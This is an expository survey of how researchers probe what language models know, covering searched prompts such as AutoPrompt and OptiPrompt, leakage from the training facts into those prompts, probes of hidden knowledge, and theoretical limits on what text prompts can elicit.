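A model may have learned a fact from sentences worded differently from the prompt that tests it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore looked for better templates in two ways. They found Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and turned the words that connect them into a template. They also translated existing templates into German and back to get paraphrases. They chose among the candidates using a separate set of facts.

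Small changes in a prompt's wording could greatly affect accuracy. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft", which is correct. For questions about religion, replacing "is affiliated with the … religion" with "who converted to" raised accuracy by 60 points. For questions about sporting positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised it by 23 points.

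| Templates | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten template per relation | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

The last row probably overstates what the models knew, because it allows them about 40 attempts at each fact, and some of those will succeed by luck.

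In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to people. Their program starts with the subject of a fact, a few placeholder tokens and a blank for the answer. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, then tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. After many rounds, the prompt for the kind of music Hall Overton played was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by the blank. Such prompts raised BERT-base's score on LAMA to 43.3 per cent.

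The search also helped with film reviews, where BERT-base scored 63.2 per cent with a handwritten prompt and 82.3 per cent with an automatic one. On the inference test RTE, neither kind of prompt did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues did not conclude that BERT lacked knowledge of inference, and a second inference test supports their caution. BERT reached 55.4 per cent with an automatic prompt on a version of SICK-E, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

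### When the prompt supplies the answer

AutoPrompt learned from up to 1,000 training facts per relation. None of them were in the test, but the search could still have used them to build common answers into the prompt. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping proper nouns and any answer from the training facts out of the prompt.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the ban was not enough. AutoPrompt's prompt for the positions that people have held contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". With this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. That answer is scored as correct whenever the person was a bishop, but giving it requires no knowledge about anyone in particular.

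Facts about some people can help to predict facts about others because the same answers recur. French, for instance, accounts for 60 per cent of the native languages in the data. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the training facts, using only the words in each subject's name and no language model, and it answered 24.6 per cent of LAMA correctly. It had learned, for example, that organizations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

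"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" also reports a test on a network with BERT's design but random weights, which contains no facts. Prompts found by AutoPrompt produced no correct answers. The paper's own method, OptiPrompt, which searches for lists of numbers to feed into the network instead of words, produced some. Those answers must have come from the facts used to train the prompts.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if BERT could predict it after they randomized some or all of its weights and then fine-tuned it on the training facts.

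| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Found by Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by almost 27 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its gain may have come from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts and probably brought out more of BERT's stored knowledge. The division between easy and hard facts is rough, since BERT may have stored many of the easy ones, and some of the hard ones may be predictable from subtler patterns.

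Common answers can raise the scores of handwritten prompts too. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a given relation was equally common. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 per cent, but its predictions stayed much the same. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52 per cent of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8 per cent of the questions.

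Cao and colleagues argue that prompts which score better mostly do so because they happen to favour the test's common answers. For the place where someone worked, "was born in" scored 40.3 per cent and "used to work in" only 11.0. BERT might have been using a related fact here, since many people work where they were born. But results from Jiang and colleagues also support the argument. When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, their best single templates did no better than the handwritten ones on BERT-base, at 22.8 per cent. On BERT-large they raised accuracy from 25.7 to 28.1 per cent, and combinations of templates improved both models.

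The drop to 16.5 per cent doesn't show that BERT had guessed all its other correct answers. An even spread of answers includes more rare ones, and models learn rare facts less well. A bias towards common answers can also hide knowledge, as it did in the calibration experiments on GPT-3.

### Answers a model recognizes but does not write

A single answer says little about how a model ranks the alternatives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer and calculate:

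```
K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs
```

A model that always ranks right answers above wrong ones has a K of 1. K depends on the method used to score the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

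They used three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when shown it with the question. The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows some of the scores from Google's Gemma 2, which has 9 billion parameters.

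| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that the model writes them orders three pairs correctly, scoring by the probability of "True" orders five correctly, and the probe orders all eight correctly. Gemma would usually answer "BMW", even though its activations contained enough information to rank both right answers first.

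The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with instruction-trained versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were right. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

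For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Sampling more answers would be a very inefficient way to bring out this knowledge.

### What a trained probe reveals

The knowledge behind those answers probably came from the model rather than the probe. The probe had not seen the test facts, and the researchers chose relations where the answer is hard to guess. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could already answer, so that it would learn what a right answer looks like in the model's activations. The probe is also a linear classifier, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't do much reasoning of its own.

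But a probe, like a searched prompt, learns from its training examples. Shin and colleagues warn that probes can therefore produce false positives. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to classify requests by whether they need outside information, require further processing, or change something in the world, such as a booking. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests, while the models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words. However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the prompts contained only four examples, so part of the gap may be due to the probes having learned the researchers' categories better.

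Choo and colleagues checked whether the wording of the requests alone could explain the probes' success. Some requests contained misleading words. One, for example, supplied a figure from a report titled "Current Stock" and then asked for that figure. On these requests, the probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 points, so the models' activations contained information that was hard to get directly from the words.

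The probe in *Inside-Out* also had an easier task than a model answering a question, because the right answer was always among the answers it scored. Of the three external scores, the probability of "True" did best in every setting, so asking a model to check an answer can already bring out more knowledge than asking for the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question. Better prompts might close more of the gap, though a better probe might widen it again.

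Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2 per cent for the models' most direct answers to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent when the researchers added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it. A probe can thus show that a model's activations distinguish a right answer from wrong ones, but not that the model can use this information when it writes, or that any prompt would make it do so.

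### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Something similar to AutoPrompt's strange wordings appears in a much simpler setting. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict coin flips, for which they could try every prompt up to a certain length.

Suppose a predictor has learned from sequences made with two coins, each used equally often. One lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. If we want it to predict flips of the 70 per cent coin, the best prompt is all heads, although a more natural choice would be a typical sequence from that coin, with some tails in it.

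The Bayesian account of prompting explains why. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent coin by 3.5 (0.7 / 0.2), and each tail multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). The table shows the effect of some five-flip prompts.

| Prompt | Odds in favour of the 70 per cent coin | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 525 to 1 | 69.9% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 56 to 1 | 69.1% |
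| 3 heads, 2 tails | 6 to 1 | 62.9% |

Five heads would be a bad prompt for a predictor trained equally on coins of every possible bias, because it would put the chance of another head at 86 per cent, which is too high. Four heads and a tail would give 71 per cent. The right prompt therefore depends on the training data as well as the task, and users of a language model rarely know what that data contained.

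Demonstrations can be a weaker prompt than the best one available, for the same reason. In a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, Wenliang and colleagues found that examples of expert play made a worse prompt than the best sequence from their exhaustive search.

The best prompt can also be hard to identify. Many prompts performed almost equally well, so searches using different samples of the same task often chose different prompts. More data did not always help. There may therefore be no deeper reason why an automatic search chose particular words. These predictors are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers say they can't use their results to predict exactly how large models behave.

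### What no text prompt can do

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on what a text prompt can make a Transformer with fixed weights do. It first shows that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can make a given set of answers sufficiently probable is NP-complete, even for a single question. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently. The proof uses Transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case, and a search for a good prompt may still do well on an ordinary model.

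Some long answers can't be elicited by any short prompt, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of a hundred tokens. Each prompt can make only a few of those answers likely, so nearly all of them are unlikely whichever ten-token prompt is used. Most would be gibberish, though, and the shortage of short prompts doesn't prevent one from eliciting a sensible answer to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

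Yu and colleagues also proved that a short prompt loses influence over a very long answer, since the model increasingly conditions on what it has already written. When a prompt is extremely long compared with the question and answer, the model gives almost the same answer to any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some Transformers.

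These results apply beyond some length, which may be far greater than the lengths people use. The two-token opening "Okay" greatly improved Olmo's solutions to mathematics problems, even though those solutions ran to thousands of tokens. A tiny prompt can therefore have a lasting effect in practice. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the average predictability of a fixed answer.

### Knowledge that is absent

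Better wording can't bring out knowledge a model doesn't have. Suppose a predictor is trained on two coins, one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and one that does so 70 per cent of the time. Its prediction is always a mixture of the two, so no prompt can make it put the chance of heads at 90 per cent. It can't properly imitate a 60 per cent coin either. A prompt can bring its first prediction to 60 per cent, but each sequence it then generates will look like flips of one of the two original coins.

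Prompts may also fail when a language hardly appears in the training text. The labels "French:" and "English:" worked on GPT-3 because it had already learned a lot of French. If the prompt named a very rare language, a model might identify the task as translation without having learned the words. Adding a dictionary to the prompt could help, but the prompt would then be supplying the knowledge rather than eliciting it.

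Demonstrations don't fill such gaps in factual knowledge. When Cao and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, such as one giving Obama's birthplace, BERT became better at answering with the right type of thing, such as a city, but it did not generally get better at choosing the right city.

BERT may lack knowledge of people's dates of birth. BERT-large got 1.4 per cent of them right in the LAMA test, less than the 1.9 per cent it would have got by always giving the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues found only one template that produced any correct dates. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which contains these dates, but BERT apparently did not retain them in a usable form.

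Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks some knowledge, because there is always another prompt to try. The evidence is stronger when very different methods all fail, such as rewording the question, offering the right answer as an option, training a probe, and briefly fine-tuning the model on other facts of the same kind. We know without testing that a model's weights can't contain facts about events after its training data ends.

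### Reading high and low scores

A high score is convincing evidence of knowledge only if methods without that knowledge score lower. On the main part of LAMA, always choosing the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0 per cent, so BERT-large's 32.3 was only about 10 points better than a method that ignores the subject. When a prompt was found by searching, its score can also be compared with the score of a network with random weights.

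Another check is to change the questions. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes tests that add "not" to a statement or put a misleading word in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can", followed by a blank. The tests added misleading words only to statements that BERT-large had completed correctly without them. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that such additions sharply reduced BERT's accuracy. BERT had evidently learned to associate birds with flying, but one irrelevant word would not make a knowledgeable person answer wrongly.

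When a model scores low, its wrong answers can help show why. *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about France, found that some base models repeatedly chose the same letter without demonstrations. The small Gemma-4-E2B favoured "A" so strongly that 38.3 per cent of its answers would have had to change to match how often each letter was correct. Demonstrations reduced this to 11.2 per cent. They did not remove the bias of models that scored no better than chance, which suggests that those models had less knowledge for a better format to reveal.

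*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can also underestimate models like GPT-3, which learned to continue text rather than fill gaps. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowledge that a test misses may surface unexpectedly later, for example when a model reveals sensitive information that its earlier answers gave no sign of.
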